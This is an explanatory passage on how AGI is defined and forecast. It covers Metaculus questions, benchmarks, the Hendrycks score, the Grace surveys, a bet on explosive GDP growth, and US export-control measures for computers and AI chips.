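Both questions require a single "unified" system, which excludes one "cobbled together" from parts that each specialise in one of the tests. Without this condition, a developer could combine a chess-style game player, a robot controller and a language model and call the bundle general AI. It is the only condition in the definition that concerns how the system is built rather than what it can do.

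The criteria suggest checking whether a system is unified by asking it to explain its reasoning on a knowledge question, or to report its progress and name objects while it builds the car. But suppose a language model reads the assembly instructions and sends short commands to a separate network that moves the robot's arms. The language model could describe every step, and the wording does not settle whether this is one system or two. In March 2025 a trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* gave the requirement for a unified system, along with Montezuma's Revenge, as a reason for betting on "no".

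The strong question can resolve in three ways, and whichever happens first decides it. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all the criteria. The developers can issue a "confident credible statement" that an existing system can meet them, even if nobody has run the tests. Or a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses can decide by majority vote. The resolution date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, so a committee that votes in 2031 could settle on a date in 2029.

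If a developer's statement is accepted, an AI company doesn't have to build a model car just to settle a forecast, but the developer may gain from the publicity. The committee can judge a system even if its developer has never heard of the question, though the answer then depends on three people's opinion of what the system could do.

### Which tests AI has passed

The written tests have become easy for leading models. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, in the 89th percentile. In 2016 a score of 600 was enough for the 75th percentile. GPT-4 also scored 86.4% on MMLU and 87.5% on Winogrande, a large set of Winograd schemas, just short of the 90% pass marks. OpenAI's o1 passed 90% on MMLU the following year. Models have improved so much since GPT-4 that Winograd schemas are unlikely to delay the weak question's resolution.

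The limit on SAT exams in the training data may be a bigger problem than the exam. Developers rarely publish their training data, which includes large parts of the web and probably more than ten SAT exams. A model could therefore get every answer right without anyone outside the company knowing whether it qualifies.

Programming raises a different difficulty, because developers have moved on from APPS to newer tests such as LiveCodeBench Pro, where the best score reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, had expected only 23% by the end of 2026. A good score on a newer test does not satisfy a condition that names APPS, so someone has to run APPS, or the developers or the committee have to vouch for the result.

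The Loebner Prize was last held in 2019, and no program ever won the silver medal. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as "ambiguous" in March 2025. The weak question can still be resolved without the contest because it requires only a test of the same type, but someone has to decide what that type was. Metaculus administrators noticed that earlier judges had asked the chatbots Winograd schemas, and concluded that the test must be adversarial, with reasonably well-informed judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this makes it the hardest of the question's four tests, since nobody is trying to make the system fail in the other three. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* gave a 60% chance before the question closed.

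AI has passed easier versions of the Turing test than the two-hour one in Metaculus's "strong" question on general AI. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego reported that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations.

The two tests of action suit language models less well. Uber's Go-Explore program completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge in 2018, but it specialised in exploring games and needed far more than 100 hours of play. A qualifying system would have to both learn the game faster and pass the other three tests. The model car test requires robotics, which 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, identifies as the part of the strong definition where AI lags.

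### Saturation

When MMLU appeared in 2020, the best model, GPT-3, averaged about 44%, so a pass mark of 90% seemed to describe a system far in the future. The leading models now all exceed that mark, so the condition no longer helps distinguish a general system from earlier ones, and a forecaster who still includes it is effectively predicting the other three tests.

Newer benchmarks have saturated even faster than forecasters expected. In 2025 Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd attributes part of the error to thinking in percentage points. If scores double at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. After five intervals, a score of 2% becomes 64%, but adding two points each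 time would give a forecast of 12%. The doubling must slow as scores approach 100%, where the test can measure little further progress.

A test can measure something important even if AI later saturates it. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new insights. But in October 2026 Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in September.

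### How the forecasts moved

The strong question was still open in early December 2026, when Metaculus's estimate from about 1,900 forecasters was 15 April 2030. The weak question was open at the end of October 2025, with an estimate of 17 October 2027. The early figures in the table come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the later ones from Metaculus and the copy on Longterm Wiki.

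| When people made the forecast | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when both estimates became more than 16 years earlier. The Decoder thought advances in language models were the likely cause. In 2025 the forecasts moved later. Between February and October, the strong question's estimate moved three years later, and the range containing the middle half of the forecast widened from about 11 years to about 17. By December 2026 the estimated date was back to the same month as in February 2025.

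Other forecasting groups have also used the strong question's definition. According to 80,000 Hours, in 2022 a group of 33 superforecasters, people with strong records on political questions, gave a median 25% chance that such a system would exist by 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, a forecasting team that had studied AI more closely, put the chance at about 28% by 2030. Since both groups used the same definition of AGI, the gap must have other causes. The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts may explain some of it.

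All these dates depend on more than when a capability arrives, because the titles of both Metaculus questions require that someone devise, test and publicly announce the system. A forecaster who expects a capable system in 2028 may reasonably answer 2030 to allow time for someone to run the tests or make a credible statement. Some critics also suspect that not everyone reads the criteria and that many people forecast their own idea of AGI.

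### Passing the tests without being general

Critics argue that a system could pass every test without being general. A developer could further train an existing language model on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The result would be a single network with no separate part for the game, and it could talk about its play while playing. It would arguably satisfy the "unified" clause and still do badly at tasks outside the list.

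Defenders reply that the tests are indicators of generality. Conversation, reasoning, mathematics and a video game have so little in common that a single system able to do all four could probably do much else. This argument is good for a system developed for other purposes, but much weaker for one trained to pass these tests, because it might be able to do little else. The criteria limit how many SAT exams and hours of play a system can train on, but they do not otherwise prohibit training for the tests. The main deterrent is that a company would gain little from it beyond publicity.

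80,000 Hours considers the strong definition too strict because AI could do remote office work or help with research before it could handle a robot, and too loose because none of the tests requires work over long periods or new scientific ideas. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises a similar worry about a rigid model that cannot develop new abilities. The market had only seven traders, who put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%.

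Events in 2026 have further supported the complaint about strictness. By April, according to Todd, AI could complete tasks that take people three hours with 80% reliability, and by October it had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. The strong question remained open throughout. It does not measure the research ability AI has gained, and it requires manual skills that such research does not need.

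### Barnett's long Turing test

Matthew Barnett, who also wrote the question on deep learning, later proposed a definition with only one test, a Turing test. The judge can ask about mathematics, jokes, law or a picture, so a single conversation can cover many abilities. There is also no fixed set of questions for a developer to prepare for.

Barnett's criteria specify much that the Loebner condition does not. The test must be "long", meaning at least two consecutive hours of communication with the judges. It must be "informed", meaning all judges and human participants have expert knowledge of current AI and how it fails. It must also be "adversarial", meaning the judges try in good faith to expose the AI while the humans try to prove they are human. The test can use any medium that lets people communicate in natural language. The question resolves when a credible document reports a pass,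 and Metaculus administrators can exclude tests with cheating or conflicts of interest.

The AI passes if at least 50% of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With ten judges and five humans, at least five judges must each rank the AI above at least one human, though not necessarily the same one. If the AI were indistinguishable from the humans, each judge would have a one in six chance of ranking it last, so about 83% of judges would rank it above at least one human. The test requires only 50%, so an AI could pass even if half the judges ranked it last, which is three times the rate expected by chance.

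Unlike the earlier questions, this definition does not depend on a dataset that can saturate or a contest that can close, and it does not require a robot. It also needs no clause about unified systems, because the judges deal with one participant and do not care how it works. But somebody must still organise a long test with expert participants and enter a model that pretends to be human.

A trader on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market that refers to Barnett's criteria, sold a position, arguing that developers heavily constrain their leading models not to appear human, so models might not pass until years after the ability exists. A judge could expose most commercial chatbots by asking for instructions for a chemical weapon and recognising the style of the refusal. In December 2025 the market's average forecast for a pass was 2032.

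### A score based on human intelligence tests

A Turing test gives a single verdict, so a failure may reveal little about which abilities an AI lacks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a score from 0% to 100%. It defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which human test scores rise and fall together. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory abilities from a list of sixteen and defined ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth ten percentage points.

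| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories. The memory tasks include summarising the end of a novel draft that the user shared the day before. Both models got at most 60% of the marks for retrieval because they often invent facts. One sample retrieval question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the correct answer is that he never campaigned there. None of the Metaculus questions tests memory from one day to the next.

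The tasks are examples of abilities, not a fixed dataset. Anyone can assess a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. The definition therefore remains usable when any one benchmark saturates, but the score is less exact because two assessors could choose different tests. Even the original figure for GPT-5 changed slightly, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) cites it as 58%.

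Another criticism, from Reynolds (2025) in *From Checklists to Clusters*, concerns the equal weights. A system with 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage still gets nine points for its speed, but Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. A system with 0% for memory storage and perfect scores in the other nine domains would score 90% overall. This is a serious objection to reading 90% as "nearly AGI", but a weaker one to the definition itself, because Hendrycks and colleagues require 100%, which a system can reach only by passing in every domain.

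*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, credits this one with fixing its ten domains in advance. If a favoured system does badly in one domain, nobody can drop that domain without openly revising the definition. The paper also finds two gaps. Success across the ten domains does not show that a system can transfer its skills to unfamiliar conditions, and the definition does not state whether a system that performs only when a person prompts it would qualify.

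Published scores have not kept up with new models. In *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the Center for AI Safety announced a dashboard that uses the definition to track the industry's progress. But in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November the paper on human-AI coevolution still used the original scores.

That delay matters for Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, where traders in October 2025 gave a 70% chance of a qualifying release before 2035. The threshold deals with most of Reynolds's objection, because a system with full marks in nine domains would still need more than half the marks in the tenth. The score must come from Hendrycks and colleagues or from a third party that credibly follows their original method. It must also appear within six months of the model's release, so a model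 that nobody assesses in that time cannot count, however capable it is.

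## Forecasts that count tasks, occupations or economic growth

A list of tests covers only the abilities its author thought to include. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, instead asks AI researchers when machines will be able to do all human work. She ran her first survey in 2016 and repeated it with almost identical questions in 2022 and 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, she ran a fourth in 2024, and its results were "coming soon" in October 2025.

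For the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace's team wrote to authors at two machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. Most of them gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The team adapted the term from Müller and Bostrom, whose definition required machines to carry out only most professions, at the level of a typical human.

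Other respondents gave dates for "full automation of labor" (FAOL), the point at which engineers could build machines to do the work of "any occupation" better than people and at lower cost. In 2023 both definitions came with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Respondents were also told to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. The results below come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). For FAOL in 2016 it gives 2136, although the original paper's figure of 122 years implies 2138.

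| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In the 2023 survey, replacing "every task" with "any occupation" moved the forecast date 69 years later, which is more than any change between surveys. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier.

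The researchers assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents did not cause this gap. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. The researchers also randomly varied the form of the question. Half the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, and the other half gave the chance by a fixed year. For HLMI, respondents who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

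### Why the two dates differ

Respondents expected full automation to become feasible decades after HLMI, although it should become feasible no later than HLMI. If machines can do every task, they can do all the tasks that make up a nurse's or an architect's job. The definition of full automation is also slightly easier to meet, since it requires only that suitable machines "could be built".

The curve fitting could in principle have created the gap, but Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found it in the raw answers too. These are the median responses from 2023:

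| What respondents estimated | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, attributes the later date to full automation requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". That contradicts the instruction for respondents to think about feasibility. Some may have ignored the instruction, and the phrase "automation of labor" perhaps makes people think of actual job losses. But in 2016 respondents from every region expected truck driving to become automatable within about 10 to 13 years, so they do not seem to have added decades for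 adoption to every job.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point out two other differences between the questions. One is that only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so someone who expects a world war might give a later date for FAOL. This could explain only a small part of the gap. If disruption rules out full automation and the questions are otherwise equivalent, a respondent would have to believe that science had only about a 7% chance of escaping major disruption within 20 years to reduce a 30% chance in that time to 2%.

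The other difference is the order of the questions. Before estimating when full automation would happen, respondents estimated when four jobs would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just thought about a job that is hard to automate could plausibly give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and pictures typical office work. The researchers did not randomize the order, so the surveys cannot be used to measure its effect.

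Respondents may also see an occupation as more than the sum of its tasks. The 2016 forecasts for a single job support this idea. North American respondents expected HLMI in 74 years but the automation of AI research in about 124, while Asian respondents expected them in 30 and 109 years. HLMI covers "every task", including an AI researcher's, so these answers conflict even when the question is about one occupation rather than all of them. In the 2023 survey, respondents estimated when AI research would be automated before they were asked to think of the last occupation to be automated. If the 2016 survey used the same order, that prompt cannot explain the conflict.

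Opinion on full automation is also polarised. Adamczewski plotted the chances that respondents' curves gave for 2080 and 2100, and found one large group near zero and another near 100%. The 2116 date is therefore more a midpoint between these groups than a typical opinion. Answers for HLMI were less sharply split.

Adamczewski regards the two definitions as two ways of asking the same question and recommends pooling the answers, which gives a median of 2073. Pooling corrects a bias in how people cite the survey. Of seven papers that cited either result, six reported only the earlier date, for HLMI, and one reported both. But the pooled date is more than 25 years later than the 2023 survey's date for HLMI and more than 40 years earlier than its date for FAOL, and a reader who sees only the pooled date would not learn how much the wording changes the forecast.

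### How stable a capability definition is

Capability definitions are considered stable because they do not depend on how engineers build AI, and the Grace surveys support this. Researchers answered the 2016 survey a year before Google introduced the transformer, and Grace could still use the same definitions in 2023, after large language models had changed the field. A question about "neuromorphic" AI would have needed much more explanation.

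But the same surveys show that forecasts based on these definitions depend heavily on wording. Two descriptions of nearly the same ability produced dates 69 years apart, so a change of definition between two surveys could be mistaken for a large change in expert opinion. This is mainly a problem for measuring expectations, because if machines that could do everything existed, they would probably meet both definitions at about the same time.

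The definitions would still be hard to apply. "Every task" means that one difficult task could delay HLMI for years after machines had taken over the rest. "More cheaply" makes the date depend on wages and chip prices. A system that did all human work better than people but cost twice as much to run would not qualify, though it could qualify later without becoming more capable. Nobody could test every task, so someone would have to judge when the definition had been met.

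### Nick Bostrom as the judge

One forecasting question named that person. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts over four months and tried to persuade one another. Some of them estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by certain years. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported these medians:

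| Group | Number who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Domain experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The expert groups were very small, and everyone stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did in the 18 months to October 2026. This is a reason to give the experts' higher figures more weight, although Todd's comparison used different questions from these forecasts.

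Naming a judge avoids several problems with lists of tests. Bostrom can consider a kind of system that nobody imagined in 2022, disregard a saturated benchmark, and reject a program trained only to pass well-known tests.

The main disadvantage is that forecasters have to predict Bostrom's standard as well as the technology. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for a system that passes four tests much like those in Metaculus's strong question, without the model car. Linear interpolation between their 2050 and 2100 forecasts gives only about a 31% chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2060. They seem to have expected him to require more than the four tests, or to wait before saying anything.

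The superforecasters apparently also expected Bostrom to accept less than full economic substitution as AGI. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world as profoundly. That is lower than the 20.5% chance they gave of Bostrom affirming that AGI exists by 2050. The comparison is rough because the follow-up survey included more people and offered no reward for accuracy, but "AGI" clearly did not mean the same thing in both questions.

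A single judge may also change his mind, decline to comment or use a word other than "AGI". Bostrom was born in 1973, so a question that runs to 2100 needs a rule in case he dies before it resolves.

Using a panel of judges reduces dependence on one person but can make the answers harder to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel what share of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The average forecast for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who was certain that 23% of members would choose "rapid" and most would choose "moderate" should answer 23%, despite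 seeing no chance of a majority for "rapid". The institute has since changed its report to describe the figure as a share of panellists.

### Definitions by economic effect

Forecasters who define advanced AI by its effects on the economy don't have to judge the AI systems themselves. In the survey after the tournament, "transformative AI" meant any scenario in which the world's inflation-adjusted GDP in one year exceeds 115% of its highest level in any earlier year.

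Even this definition produced inconsistent answers. The median superforecaster gave transformative AI a 3.8% chance by 2070. When the same survey described the same rise in GDP without calling it transformative AI, the median was 3% by 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because it covers a longer period. For experts, the figures were 16% and 10%. The label seems to have affected people's estimates.

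The threshold is also much harder to meet than Bostrom affirming that AGI exists. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.75% chance that world GDP would make such a jump by 2100 and about a 75% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by then. Most of them evidently expected AGI without explosive growth.

In August 2026 five people bet on a similar threshold for the United States. The terms are in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if real GDP per capita rises by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win if it does not. The agreement consists of three separate bets:

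| For fast growth | Stake | Against fast growth | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

At these odds, each side breaks even on average if the chance of fast growth is 20%. For MacAskill's stake:

20% × $40,000 = 80% × $10,000

The bet therefore suggests that MacAskill puts the chance above 20% and Moll puts it below, but it does not show either man's exact estimate. Money may also be worth less in a much richer society, which gives the fast-growth side a reason to want better odds. The parties adjust the payments for inflation but not for this effect. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

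### How the growth bet is measured

The parties use a quarterly series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. If G is real GDP per capita, the fast-growth side wins as soon as some quarter Q satisfies:

G in quarter Q ≥ 1.15 × the highest G in any quarter up to one year before Q

The comparison with the highest earlier level excludes recoveries from recessions. Suppose GDP per capita falls from 100 to 85 and returns to 100 a year later. It has grown by nearly 18% in that year but is no higher than its earlier peak. It would have to reach 115 to meet the bet's condition.

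The bet counts only human beings in the population. Otherwise, GDP per capita could fall sharply if statisticians decided to count AI systems as people. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties will wait for the bureau's third estimate for that quarter, and later revisions will not reopen the bet. If no quarter has qualified when the bureau first publishes its figure for the end of 2033, Moll and Ho win. A neutral arbiter, whom the parties have yet to choose, will settle any dispute.

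None of these terms defines AI, so the parties do not need to agree on whether a system is general, whether it counts as one system or several, or how it works. No company has to run a test or reveal a design, and the government will publish the figures regardless of the bet. The bet also directly measures adoption, which the researchers in Grace's surveys had to disregard.

The bet's result, however, will reveal little about AI's abilities. The fast-growth side would win even if a boom had some other cause, although it is hard to think of another likely cause of 15% growth. A more serious problem is that very capable AI might not produce such growth. Moll and Imas (2026) say in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, yet Moll has bet against explosive growth. A sceptic who expected AI progress to stop tomorrow would take the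 same side of the bet.

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires automation to spread quickly through the whole economy and AI to speed up research. People must also keep spending heavily on what AI makes, firms must invest, customers must be able to buy the output, and AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much value. Spending matters because each industry affects GDP roughly in proportion to its share of spending. If AI doubled the output of services that make up 5% of spending and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by only about 5%. If those services then became very cheap, their share could shrink, and further improvements would add even less. GDP may also miss some of the benefits of AI.

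A 15% threshold excludes growth that most economists would find astonishing. Moll and Imas consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and they calculate that 4.7% a year would double the economy in 15 years. They also cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has said that AI could raise growth to roughly 10–15% a year. Nearly all of that range is below the threshold. Moll and Ho would still win the bet if GDP per capita grew 14% a year for five years, which would almost double it.

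*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three possible paths for the US economy to 2030. Growth reaches 15% only in the extreme one, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Even 15% might not be enough for the bet, because it is growth in total GDP and the bet is about GDP per person. If the population grew by 0.5% in the same year, growth per person would be about 14.4%.

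## Export controls on computers, by design and by speed

Governments classified computers for export long before they tried to regulate AI. For about thirty years, their control lists have defined some computers by design and others by speed, providing the longest record of how the two kinds of definition hold up over time. The lists cover hardware, but since 2022 the United States has used them to limit who can train advanced AI.

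If a product matches an entry on a control list, the exporter may need a government licence, depending on the destination and the buyer. More than forty countries agree on a common list through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group founded in 1996, and each country enforces its own version.

### Systolic, neural and optical computers

Entry 4A004 on the US list covers three designs, along with parts specially made for them. The definitions come from the Wassenaar list:

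- In a systolic array computer, the flow and modification of data are "dynamically controllable at the logic gate level by the user".
- A neural computer can "mimic the behaviour of a neuron or a collection of neurons". It has a hardware capability to change the weights and numbers of the connections between its components, based on previous data.
- An optical computer uses light to represent data, and its logic elements are based on "directly coupled optical devices".

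Engineers use "systolic array" differently, to mean a grid of simple units that multiply numbers, add them to running totals and pass data to their neighbours at each tick of a clock. Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which train and run many of its AI models, are built around such grids. A TPU's user chooses the program and the data but can't change the connections between its logic gates, which are fixed at the factory. A TPU therefore probably isn't a systolic array computer in the legal sense. The legal definition better fits a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose owner can rewire its logic.

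The neural computer entry fits some neuromorphic hardware quite well. Intel's Loihi 2 chip, for example, can adjust the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons as signals arrive. An ordinary AI accelerator stores a network's weights in memory as data, and software updates them, so it probably lacks the hardware capability that the definition requires. The entry therefore seems to cover an experimental chip but not the hardware that trained the leading models. It also sets no minimum speed, so even a tiny neuromorphic chip could qualify.

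These categories have barely changed since an early version of the Wassenaar list, which named the same three designs. But in the entry just before them, the limit on the speed of data links has since risen 25-fold, from 80 megabytes per second to 2 gigabytes per second.

The US entry is still in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the Commerce Department's chip rules, kept the three designs and added a paragraph, 4A004.z, for computers of these designs that also meet the new performance limits for AI chips. Within the entry, the stricter chip licensing rules apply only to computers that meet those limits.

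There is no well-known case of a regulator using the three design categories to control a commercial AI chip. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, since regulators usually keep individual classification decisions confidential. But when the United States restricted AI chips in 2022, it wrote new entries based on performance.

### From MTOPS to weighted teraflops

The first US speed measure was composite theoretical performance (CTP), which officials calculated in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) from 1991. In 1996 an exporter needed a licence to sell a computer above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in a country such as China or Russia, or above 2,000 MTOPS to a military one. The government raised the limit to 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, which was about 27 times the 1996 limit for civilian buyers.

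Ordinary processors were improving so fast that a fixed limit would soon have covered office computers. Apple joked about this in a 1999 television advertisement that showed tanks surrounding its new Power Mac G4.

Raising the control threshold could not fix the flaws in the formula for composite theoretical performance (CTP). The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) that CTP no longer ranked computers correctly. It greatly overstated the performance of machines built from ordinary processors compared with vector supercomputers, whose processors work on whole rows of numbers at once. Calculating CTP sometimes required a manufacturer's confidential design details, and even then experts could disagree about the result. The United States and Japan proposed a replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), which the Wassenaar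 members accepted unanimously in 2005. The US switched to APP in April 2006.

For a computer with n processors, the formula is:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak rate of 64-bit additions and multiplications, in trillions per second. W is an "architecture adjustment factor" of 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). The bureau based the higher factor on the share of peak speed that vector machines achieved in the applications it cared about. The speed measure therefore included an architecture-based definition, and a note specified how many vector units and registers a processor needed to qualify for the 0.9 factor.

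The network between the processors affected the score even more. In one of the guide's examples, an AMD processor runs at 2.6 billion cycles per second and completes two operations per cycle, which gives it 0.00156 WT. A Cray XT3 supercomputer joins 1,024 of them through a specially designed network, so their scores add up to about 1.6 WT. If a buyer connects similar processors through ordinary Ethernet, only the fastest single server counts, so a cluster of a thousand four-processor servers scores 0.00624 WT, the same as one of those servers.

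The main US limit in 2006 was 0.75 WT, so the Cray was over it and the cluster was far below. The bureau treated InfiniBand, a faster off-the-shelf network, the same way as Ethernet. Many of the clusters that train large AI models later used InfiniBand.

By 2018 the limit had risen to 29 weighted teraflops (WT), nearly 39 times the original figure. Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) also gives a score of zero to any chip that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic. This mattered little in 2006, but deep learning works well with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a chip designed only for AI could be extremely fast and still score zero.

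### The 2022 chip rule

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced a measure that counted operations on short numbers. It multiplied a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, excluding connections to ordinary working memory.

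Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI chip, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 scored only 4% above the limit of 4,800, and its links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions.

The rule also named designs, including artificial neurons, spiking units and units that compute with light, but only as examples of components whose operations count. Under the formula, a unit that updates its output from N inputs performs 2N − 1 operations. This handles unusual hardware more flexibly than entry 4A004, because a neuromorphic chip becomes subject to control when it is fast enough. The older speed entries used design names similarly. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2008) specified that the entry for digital computers included vector and array processors.

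Nvidia responded with a chip for China called the A800. It had the same arithmetic speed as the A100, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, so it did not meet the second condition. The H800 was a similar version of the newer and much faster H100.

The link condition had a sound technical basis, because developers divide a large model among many chips that must keep exchanging results during training, and slow links delay this work. But engineers can reduce the delay by reorganising the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

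### Total processing performance and performance density

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that some uncontrolled chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the bureau's October 2023 revision dropped the condition on data-transfer speed between chips. The A800 and H800 then came under control because of their arithmetic speed alone.

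The revision also tidied up the formula. Companies had complained that there were several ways to calculate the 2022 score. For example, the rule took the bit length of an operation from its longest input or output. The A100 can multiply 16-bit numbers and add the results to a 32-bit total, so a literal reading would have doubled its score to 9,984. The new measure, total processing performance (TPP), uses the length of the numbers being multiplied:

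TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

Each step counts as two operations. The A100 performs 156 trillion steps per second, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same as before.

Without the link condition, buyers could also get around a limit on each chip's speed by buying more, smaller chips. The bureau therefore added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres, counting only circuits made with modern, non-planar transistors. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a performance density of about 6.0.

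Suppose a manufacturer split the A100 into three equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but three together would match the original. Splitting a chip does not change its density, however, so each piece would still be at about 6.0. The 2023 limits cover all three pieces:

| Level of control | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
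| Lighter | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lighter | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

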